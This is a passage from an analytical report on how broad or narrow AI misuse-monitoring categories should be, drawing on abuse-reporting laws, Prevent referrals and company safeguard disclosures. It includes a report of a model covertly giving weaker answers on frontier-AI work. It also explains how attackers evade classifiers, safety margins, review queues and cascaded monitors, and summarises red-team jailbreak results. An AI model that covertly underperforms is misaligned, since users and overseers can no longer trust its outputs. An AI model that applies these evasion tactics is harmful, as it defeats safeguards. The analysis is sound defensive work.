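| Universal duty to report child abuse | States with different laws, and some counties over time | Reports and confirmed cases |

Gara and colleagues' study of Italian bank inspections provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because it has a comparison group and data from before and after the inspections. But the inspections put pressure on banks without changing the legal definition of a suspicious transaction, and a high-quality report doesn't necessarily lead to a criminal being caught. The US money laundering data include prosecutions, which are a closer measure of catching criminals, but they have no comparison group.

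The child abuse research is better evidence than the Meta or CyberTipline figures on whether broadening finds real cases. Several teams using different data found that a universal reporting duty made little or no difference to the number of confirmed victims of physical abuse, or to the chance that a report would be confirmed. But states adopt such laws for their own reasons and may differ in other ways that affect the results. Meta changed several policies at once and measured the effects itself. The CyberTipline figures are the weakest evidence about breadth because the largest jump came from one company's decision to scan its training data, not from a change in the law.

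None of these comparisons gives a reliable count of the severe cases a system missed. Confirmed child abuse comes closest, but it ranges from a single injury to prolonged violence, and confirmation depends partly on how much time investigators have. Ho and colleagues also left out reports in which the child died, so their results don't cover the most severe cases.

Luo and colleagues compared deaths from maltreatment, which depend less on how many reports investigators confirm. They found no statistically significant difference between states with strong and weak reporting duties. But an estimated 2,000 such deaths occur nationwide each year, and states within each group differed widely, so one year of data could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

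## Which threats are missed when categories are narrow?

Defenders of broad monitoring have no reliable count of missed cases, so their evidence is mostly individual failures where investigators have pieced together who knew what and when.

A monitor can miss a threat because no category covers it, which I'll call a coverage miss. In a threshold miss, the monitor flags the threat, but reviewers decide it isn't serious enough to act on. Adding or widening categories can fix only coverage misses. To fix threshold misses, a company has to change how it handles the cases it has already flagged.

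### Tumbler Ridge: flagged but not referred

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the miss came from the threshold for telling the police. OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 but decided not to report it to them. O'Leary cited the lack of credible and imminent planning and the need to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

An existing misuse category already covered the account, so a wider one would not have helped, but the looser referral criteria might have. OpenAI had begun refining those criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. Global News asked the company when the changes took effect and got no answer. The shooting took place only 16 days before the letter. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them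 to accounts it had recently banned and might have warned the police in time.

The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. This was a failure to recognise someone the organisation already knew about, as with the misspelled watchlist entry for Tamerlan Tsarnaev. Neither broader categories nor a lower threshold would have fixed it.

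Some OpenAI employees may have wanted to warn the police at the time. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff had seen signs of real-world violence in the account and urged the company's leaders to contact the police. British Columbia and the local school board made a similar claim in a lawsuit they filed in a US federal court on 21 September 2026. Their complaint alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that OpenAI's leaders declined (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

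No court has tested these allegations. By Sharma's count, this was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in that court, and when it was filed, the company had not answered the substance of any of them. Courts also have not decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn the police. The complaint relies on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist.

If the allegations are true, the reviewers were not too busy or tired to recognise the threat. That would be evidence against overload as the explanation for this miss, but it would not be an argument for wider categories.

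### What the looser threshold has produced

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. That is a small number for the world's police forces. Overload would be more likely among OpenAI's own reviewers, and the company has not published how many cases they read to find those 200.

OpenAI said the referrals had helped disrupt violent plots, and Rijo found that it supported this with links to two news reports. One described a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so he must have been arrested in June, before the quarter began. His lawyer denies that he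 is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Two examples can't show how many referrals proved useful. OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals or how many concerned a threat to a particular person. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any particular figures. Even a full list of arrests would cover only the users it referred. To estimate misses, OpenAI would also need to know how many of the users it reviewed but did not refer went on to hurt someone.

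### Southport: dangerous but without a clear ideology

Britain's Prevent programme tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Schools, hospitals and other public bodies have a legal duty to help, and their staff refer people they are worried about to the police. If the police think someone is at risk of being drawn into terrorism, they can pass the case to Channel, whose local panels offer voluntary support such as mentoring.

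On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case before it reached Channel. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025), an earlier review found that officials had mostly followed the policies of the time but might have put too much emphasis on ideology. UK law counts violence as terrorism only if it serves a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and Rudakubana had no clear cause.

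Anderson (2025) examined the case in *Lessons for Prevent* as the government's interim Prevent commissioner. He noted that Rudakubana had already shown an interest in terrorism and some violent behaviour. An assessor had recommended that the police gather more information about him. They did not, and Anderson believes they should have.

This was a coverage miss in practice, though the written policy didn't quite exclude such cases. Counter-terrorism police had treated people fascinated by violence as relevant to Prevent since 2019, but had handled them inconsistently. In 2023, an official review recommended that referrals have an identifiable ideological element. The government accepted this but never added it to the guidance. An AI company could create a similar gap if its policy covered a harm but its reviewers applied a narrower definition, or its classifier was trained on examples that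 reflected one.

Anderson recommended clarifying that Prevent covers people who are fascinated by extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks but have no fixed ideology. He drew on ten cases of lone attackers who used or threatened extreme violence but did not face terrorism charges. One of them, Jake Davison, shot five people dead in Plymouth in 2021, some years after his mother had contacted Prevent about him. Under an interim policy from March 2025, the police already had to gather information in most such cases, and a regional coordinator had to approve any decision to close one before it reached Channel.

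But coverage alone doesn't prevent attacks. Danyal Hussein, another of the ten, murdered two sisters in 2020 after Channel had taken on his case. Anderson also reviewed the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. Ali was an Islamist, the kind of person Prevent was built to find, and Channel accepted him after his school referred him in 2014. He met a mentor once, hid his beliefs, and never had the further meetings the police commissioned.

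In April 2026, the chair of the public inquiry into Southport concluded that the most important failure was that no organisation took responsibility for the risk Rudakubana posed, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). Agencies assessed him, closed his case and handed him on. A wider definition at Prevent would have helped only if Prevent had then kept the case. The government agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations and set up a taskforce on extreme violence without an ideology. The inquiry's second phase, on how to manage such people, is due to report in spring 2027.

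### Would wider coverage swamp Prevent?

The main objection to covering people fascinated by violence is that there are too many of them. Prevent staff told the Home Office that the change in referrals after Southport had left them too stretched to consider each decision properly. Many had also become more risk averse, especially about people with no clear ideology. The Home Office concluded that a wider programme would need significant investment.

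The latest figures cover the year to September 2025. The table draws on a news report republished by SACPA (2026), a safeguarding association, and on figures from Bro Radio.

| | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All referrals | 7,408 | 10,293 |
| Extreme right-wing concerns | 1,480 | 2,103 |
| Islamist concerns | 945 | 860 |
| Share taken on by Channel | about 10% | 18% |

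Total referrals rose by 39%. According to LBC, 56% of the latest ones, or about 5,800, concerned people with no identified ideology.

The share of referrals that Channel took on almost doubled, and the number of cases rose from roughly 740 to 1,850. If the extra referrals had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen. This is evidence against critics who expect broadening to fill a system with useless cases. But the interim policy directed police to move more cases forward, and nervous staff may have forwarded some that they would once have closed. The extra cases may therefore reflect looser criteria more than greater danger.

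Referrals about Islamist extremism, which the government regards as the main terrorist threat, fell by 9%, but the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) shows that Channel took on more Islamist cases than the year before. This is some evidence against another worry, that troubled teenagers will crowd out Islamist extremists. The thresholds review also found that frontline staff lacked confidence in telling strict religious practice from extremism, and narrowing Prevent would not solve that problem.

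The system is still under strain. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which made it more likely that different areas would treat similar people differently. But the auditors saw little justification for the size of Prevent's underspend in recent years, so the government could probably have relieved some of the pressure without narrowing the categories. They did not find that the extra cases had caused anyone to miss a terrorist, and they warned that it is inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism.

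Many of the people referred are children. Safeguarding Network's *Prevent, violence fixation and the children falling between services* reports that 79% of 4,715 child referrals in one year were closed without going further. The Children's Commissioner for England argues that Prevent may be the wrong service for some of these children, and wants other services to respond more strongly to those fixated on violence without an extremist ideology. On this view, these cases need a response, but not necessarily from the counter-terrorism police.

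### Biology: research that a narrow weapons list allows

Anthropic widened its biology category before any known attack. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, so the company aimed its classifiers mostly at novices who might try to recreate known biological weapons. By 2026 its models could help with complex scientific work, and the company could no longer rule out that they would help experts.

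A list of known weapons is a poor defence against experts. It can't include an agent nobody has made yet, and an expert may need help with data analysis or experimental design more than with the facts on the list. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited a test in which the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

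In September, Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research by users of its older or less capable models. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and stressed that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

| Research | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests, which led Anthropic to investigate |
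| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest |
| Studying how poxviruses disable immune defences | Allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on venom toxins | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

The chikungunya and bird flu cases suggest that a narrow category can work well for the subjects it covers. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got only limited help, mainly with clerical work, data analysis and study design, because the weaker models could do little more.

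The other three cases are better evidence for broad categories. In both toxin cases the classifier worked as designed, because it was meant to keep known weapons away from novices and the researchers were experts working on new compounds. Fable 5's classifier, which still blocks most virology, toxicology and molecular design, would probably have stopped much of this work. Anthropic found no biological misuse of Fable 5 in the period, but the model was available for less than three months of that time.

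The venom project's stated goal was to find new painkillers, so a classifier that blocked the project would also have blocked that search. Anthropic concluded that for such work it needs information about the account and the institution as well as a classifier. It already had some information of this kind. The poxvirus account shared proxies with a network of banned accounts, and Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for getting round its regional restrictions. A company can therefore catch some of the people a narrow category misses without widening it.

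Nobody knows whether any of the five projects would have led to a weapon, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account. The company did publish a rough measure of how common such cases are. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Although Anthropic had good reason to examine these users, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

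The same report describes a gap outside biology. Anthropic found six groups or individuals using Claude to develop conventional weapons or support weapons programmes, including a cell in Yemen whose guided rocket project had reached a live field test. Anthropic's usage policy already forbade this work, but its classifiers were evidently not catching enough of it, and the company has since launched new ones for weapons development and high-yield explosives. This supports the defenders' claim that companies often learn which categories they need only after someone has misused the model.

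### How many similar cases came to nothing?

Once people know that someone became a killer, hindsight bias makes earlier warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Inquiries make this bias worse because they study the attacker's file closely but rarely read the files of people who looked just as dangerous and never hurt anyone.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and one of the users later kills someone. Investigators read that user's conversations and find a grievance, an interest in guns and a detailed fantasy of an attack. If four of the other accounts show the same signs, referring every such account to the police would give them five cases to find one killer, and if 400 do, it would give them 401. Investigators can't learn how many other accounts show these signs by reading only the killer's conversations.

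Even 401 referrals might be worthwhile, because a mass shooting is so terrible that a small chance of preventing one can justify a lot of police work. But the police would also investigate 400 people for what they had typed in private, though none of them were going to hurt anyone. Anyone who argues from Tumbler Ridge for a lower threshold needs at least a rough estimate of how many such people would be investigated.

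According to The Logic, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to go back over messages it had flagged in the past year, and said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were under way. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm that it would apply the new criteria to old cases. If OpenAI did so, the number of accounts that met the criteria, and what those users did next, would show how unusual the shooter's account was.

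If all ten attackers on the list Anderson used had been referred to Prevent in the latest year, they would have made up only about 1 in 580 of that year's referrals without an ideology. That is a rough upper limit, and the real share is probably much lower, because the ten cases come from many years and not everyone on the list was known to Prevent. But the list is not a complete count of such attacks, and it leaves out anyone Prevent dissuaded.

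Critics of broad referral cite a figure that may count missed threats as non-threats. GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* describes an independent commission's finding that more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred to Prevent since 2015 raised no counter-terrorism concerns. If that figure reflects how officials closed the cases, the 90% includes Rudakubana, whose case the police closed three times.

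Better evidence would come from following up closed cases. Anderson notes that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, uses automated searches to find people it once investigated who have become active again. Nobody does this for people once referred to Prevent. Since 2022 the police have checked for earlier Prevent referrals after killings and suicides, but these checks cover only people who did harm, so they can't show how many similar people did no harm.

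The hindsight objection is weaker when someone raised the alarm beforehand. Rudakubana's school raised it three times. If British Columbia's allegations are true, OpenAI's reviewers also raised the alarm eight months before the shooting. It still matters how often teachers and reviewers raise such alarms about people who turn out to be harmless.

Repeat referrals seem to be fairly rare. The 10,293 Prevent referrals in the latest year concerned 9,957 people, so at most 336 of them were referred more than once in that period. The number would be higher over several years, and Rudakubana's three referrals were spread over that long. But the police could look again at a few hundred people a year without widening any category.

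## How do attackers respond to broader and narrower categories?

Attackers keep trying until something gets through, and ordinary users who are blocked may reword their requests or switch to another model. The comparisons so far don't account for these reactions, which can make a broad category more or less useful than its error rates suggest.

### Why a wide margin can absorb a jailbreak

An attacker may find a way to make requests look slightly safer to a classifier than they are. This gets the attacker dangerous help if the classifier starts blocking exactly where requests become dangerous. If the classifier also blocks a safety margin of probably harmless requests, the same trick only gets requests in that margin through.

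Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and expects to see many of them on Fable 5. It is more concerned about narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class. A margin doesn't rule out either of the last two, but an attacker needs a stronger technique to get past it.

Before the launch, outside testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though some got past the margin. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the test results in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get an answer to a single offensive hacking request and two days to extend the technique to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Earlier systems had been completely broken within hours.

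These results show that Anthropic's safeguards together slow down skilled attackers, but not how much of the delay comes from the margin. Fable 5.1 is a better test of the margin because it resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 while blocking much less of the harmless security work. Either Fable 5's wider margin had added little protection, or improvements to the classifier or the model made up for narrowing it.

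### The Amazon report as a test

Two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

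Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as a precaution. By this account, the margin worked as intended, because the researchers got past the boundary but found nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

The exploit code fits this account less well. In the policy that Anthropic published after the model's return, finding flaws that other models can find is a low-risk use, and much of it falls in the margin, but developing exploits is a high-risk use that Anthropic means to block. The exploit code therefore seems to fall beyond the margin by subject, even if it was easy to write.

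The comparison with weaker models also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A technique tried on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Fable's underlying model can find flaws that other models can't. To learn whether the margin would have held, a tester would have to use the same technique on software with vulnerabilities only the strongest model can find.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

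US officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government gave it 90 minutes to do so and provided no details of the threat. The export controls arrived that evening, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained, while the official was concerned with what the model behind the safeguards could do, so the two sides could agree on every fact in the report and still disagree about its severity. The government had reason to worry about even harmless output if a small breach makes a large one more likely. But if small breaches are routine and stay small, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government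 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues, recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer because it was assessing a flaw in its own product while that product was off the market. It had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. A source familiar with the government's thinking called the company "overly confident" and said it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

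Others supported Anthropic's view, though none was fully independent of the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response was out of proportion. Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested its safeguards before and after the July update and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion. Amazon's interests were mixed because, as a major investor in Anthropic, it had reason not to damage the company.

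The same question came up in June over another claimed jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had bypassed only the model's conversational refusals and had not disabled the separate classifiers. It said a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

Anthropic's draft severity scale would make judgments about the seriousness of a jailbreak more consistent. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. If the first score is zero, the total is zero regardless of the others. Based on Anthropic's own comparison, the Amazon finding would probably score zero or close to it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, which reduces Anthropic's conflict of interest,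 although they sell AI models too. An outsider could reduce it further by repeating the comparison with weaker models.

The case also shows a drawback of wide margins that is missing from the argument for them. The more a company blocks, the more harmless behaviour counts as a jailbreak when somebody unlocks it. If Fable 5 had been allowed to review code in this way, Amazon's researchers would have had much less to report. Anthropic responded to the breach of the margin by blocking more, and programmers got more false alarms.

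### Hidden and visible safeguards

Attackers learn from visible blocks. When Fable 5 switches to a weaker model and displays a notice, the user knows the request crossed the boundary and can try a different one.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that down to 10%, the company has to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%. Without a better classifier, it can do this only by blocking more requests, most of them harmless. The attacker's chance of success will be higher if they learn from each failure, and lower if a ban cuts their attempts short.

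Anthropic tried to avoid the problem for one category. At launch, Fable 5 covertly gave weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Goldman reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and Mowshowitz puts the share of organisations affected at 0.1%.

In a post quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

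AI researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and others accused the company of "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a worry that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably because they wouldn't know when it was holding back. Critics also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead over competitors. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, though the company also cited the risks of faster AI development and of helping foreign adversaries.

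Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The company warned that a visible switch made the safeguard easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a time. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category altogether.

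Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's technical reasoning but thought it left out the largest harm, which is that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests can make people suspicious of many more. Anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may wonder whether the safeguard caused it. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often. In the formula for setting a margin, c is the harm from one needless fallback, so it doesn't include the harm to people whose requests the classifier didn't affect.

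It is hard to tell how large the trade-off was in practice. Users could not check the 0.03% estimate because they could not see when the safeguard triggered. Anthropic's revised system card no longer gives an estimate where it describes the visible version. The increase in false positives is therefore the company's prediction, based on a plausible argument, not a published measurement.

Alerts that go to a review queue are also invisible to the user, but they don't alter the answer. They can target a narrow category without showing attackers where its boundary is or making honest users doubt what they read, but a harmful request gets a full answer before anyone reviews it. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An attacker who probes a visible boundary therefore at least leaves a record.

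### When ordinary users learn to reword

A user who rewords a blocked request several times might be an attacker looking for a gap. This behaviour becomes a weaker sign of an attack as a monitor blocks more harmless requests, because the people who made them also have good reason to reword them. On the day after Fable 5's launch, for example, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI.

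Suppose one blocked user in 1,000 is an attacker, and every attacker rewords. If only 2% of the other 999 users also reword, about one rewording user in 21 is an attacker, and an investigator might reasonably look at everyone who rewords. If half of the others reword, the proportion falls to about one in 500, and rewording becomes a weak signal even though the attackers behave the same way.

The best evidence that ordinary users adapt in this way comes from social media, where people use coded language, or "algospeak", to avoid automated moderation. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use it to get around moderation they consider excessive. They have a financial motive, because they earn less when a platform suppresses their videos.

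Harmful communities also use coded language. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a self-compounding problem in which platforms ban particular terms and people who promote eating disorders invent replacements. A moderator therefore can't tell from coded language alone whether the person using it has something to hide.

However, disguising a message can also make it harder for a model to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on examples of COVID-19 misinformation written in increasingly heavy code. As the code got heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation but also understood the coded terms less well. An attacker who disguises a request to an AI model may face the same trade-off, because a model that misunderstands the request is unlikely to give a useful answer.

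That experiment measured how coded language affects detection, but it used only language models and covered one subject in English. The TikTok and eating disorder papers describe why people use coded language. To work out how much a broad AI misuse category weakens rewording as a warning sign, a company would also need to know how many blocked users reword their requests and how many of those who do are attackers. It could estimate the first number from its own logs and compare it before and after a category changed.

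### Cover in a crowded queue

False alarms can also protect attackers who make no effort to hide. In the earlier example, a team reads 5,000 alerts a day. Adding a category of minor misuse to the shared queue cut the chance that a reviewer would open a given severe alert from nearly 100% to about 8%.

A crowded review queue is less likely to hide an attacker who needs many attempts. If each of ten separate alerts has an 8% chance of being opened, a reviewer has about a 57% chance of opening at least one. The crowded queue therefore helps attackers most when they need only one or two requests. Safeguards that force repeated attempts partly offset the problem, provided the monitor keeps raising alerts.

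This argument is based on the arithmetic of queues, not on observations of attackers. Attackers benefit from the delay whether or not they know about the queue. Like other effects of a crowded queue, this benefit doesn't apply to blocking classifiers.

### Moving to another model

An attacker who can't get help from one model may try another. If the second has fewer safeguards, or runs on the attacker's own computer, the company behind the first model can no longer ban the account or warn anybody. Broad categories could therefore push misuse to places where nobody is monitoring it.

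When a blocked user switches to another model, the effect of the block depends on what that model can do. Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so blocking someone who wanted only those protects nobody, and the company that blocks them loses a chance to notice them.

Legitimate users also have reasons to leave. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argues that Anthropic's restrictions strengthen the case for open models, which users can trust, modify and control. He says the restrictions motivated his colleagues who build such models. If he is right, a broad category could both send people to unmonitored alternatives and improve those alternatives. His evidence is how people he knows reacted in the days around the launch, and he doesn't count how many users switched.

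Several cases described earlier show that people move to other models when one refuses them. Hugging Face switched to an open model during its investigation of a break-in, and customers of one model-routing company wanted to depend less on Claude. Of these, only the bird flu researcher was doing the kind of work that a misuse category is meant to stop. That researcher moved to weaker models from the same company, so Anthropic could still see the requests.

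A fallback encourages this kind of move. As Mowshowitz points out, users who trigger Fable 5's classifiers still get Opus 4.8, the best model available to them before the launch. They have less reason to leave than if they got a refusal, and Anthropic continues to monitor those who stay.

These individual cases don't show how often attackers move to other models, and a company's own totals may not either. If weapons requests fell by half after a company widened its biology category, it might have deterred the people who stopped sending them, or those people might be sending the same requests to a model it can't monitor. The company could learn something by comparing how many blocked accounts and how many similar unblocked accounts stopped using its service altogether, but it would still have to find out where those users went.

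## Can monitors cover more categories without losing severe threats?

A company that drives users away with false alarms, or fills its reviewers' day with trivial alerts, often treats every request and alert the same way. It could instead check traffic in stages, respond according to severity, verify people who need dual-use help, and have an AI model read alerts before people do. Companies have published tests of these designs, mostly for weapons and cybersecurity, but usually tested each one separately.

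### Checking in stages

A cascade is a first check that takes little compute and flags widely, followed by a more accurate check of what it flagged. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* starts with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the internal activity a model already produces as it writes an answer. If that score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The system blocks the answer only if a weighted average of the two scores is also high.

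A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal, so developers can let the probe flag far more than they would want to block. Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system flagged only 0.05%. At 10 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flags.

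The first Constitutional Classifiers had a rate of 0.38%, but most of the improvement since then did not come from the cascade. Anthropic's later version of the older design flagged 0.073% of live traffic. A single large classifier that read every exchange flagged 0.038%, which was less than the final cascade flagged.

The cascade's clearest advantage is that it needs little computing. It used 3.5% as much as the older design and about a fortieth as much as the single large classifier. An earlier cascade, which used a small language model instead of a probe as its first stage, needed 28% as much as the older design. The small model accounted for about 77% of that system's computing because it had to process everything.

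Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack each system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one on the final cascade in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final cascade.

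The difference between the two designs is uncertain because the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

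All these systems covered the same four kinds of weapons, so the tests don't show what happens when more categories are added. If a company added ten similar monitors for other harms, and each escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the more compute-intensive classifiers would read about 60% of all exchanges. Total computation would rise from 3.5% to about 39% of what the older design used. Although cascades reduce the computation needed for each category, the flag rate would still reach 0.55%, or 55,000 a day, if the monitors' final flags did not overlap either.

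### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a cascade with a different first step, in which a fast classifier decided whether a message was about biology at all. If it was, a reasoning model classified the content as weapons work, high-risk dual use or low-risk dual use, and decided whether the user could see it.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
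|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A cascade cannot catch a threat that its first stage misses, so its recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the threats passed to it. If the rates in the table applied to the same dangerous messages, the two stages together would catch about 80% of them.

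That figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling live traffic but tested the reasoning monitor on difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Recall on straightforward requests was probably higher. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* judged the model's training and the monitor moderately robust, but warned that sophisticated users might get past them more often than the test cases did.

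By July 2026 the same design also covered cybersecurity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports the two stages' combined recall on a difficult test set that experts had checked.

| | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The card gives no precision figures, so readers can't tell how much of the biology monitor's high recall comes from more accurate classification and how much from simply flagging more. The cybersecurity monitor's miss rate was almost four times the biology monitor's, so a design that works for one category may work much less well for another.

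Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages and a reasoning monitor whose performance it calls comparable to GPT-5.5's. For higher-risk uses, it describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage then means a short wait for the user.

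### Different responses to different levels of severity

Cascades remove false alarms but not correct alerts about trivial misuse. A company has to treat severe cases differently to avoid losing them among the trivial ones. Anthropic's four tiers for cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 are a published example of how to divide the cases.

| Tier | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block all of it |
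| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

The tiers rank requests by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover unrelated harms such as fraud without malware, cheating in games and bypassing websites' bot checks, but separate classifiers block some of these. Adding a separate classifier for fraud needn't change the threshold for malware.

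However, the scheme governs blocking. For an ordinary user of Fable 5, the top two tiers lead to the same result, and Anthropic doesn't describe separate review queues for them. A company could also use the four tiers to decide which requests people review. It might send every prohibited request to a reviewer, send high-risk requests only when an account makes several, and count the rest. Reviewers would then have a short queue even if the blocking classifier covered many kinds of requests.

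Counting by account could miss a threat if a single high-risk request is the only warning. It works better for threats that require persistence. OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need repeated help with problems at many steps, and expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens or hundreds of turns. Accounts that reach a set level of risk get deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

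A company can also use broad categories for some users and narrow ones for others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse most dual-use cybersecurity work under a second, more cautious boundary, which the company applies to accounts it considers higher risk. If those accounts are 1% of the total, the other 99% avoid the extra false positives. But an attacker with a new account and no suspicious history would also face only the narrow categories.

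### Verifying who is asking

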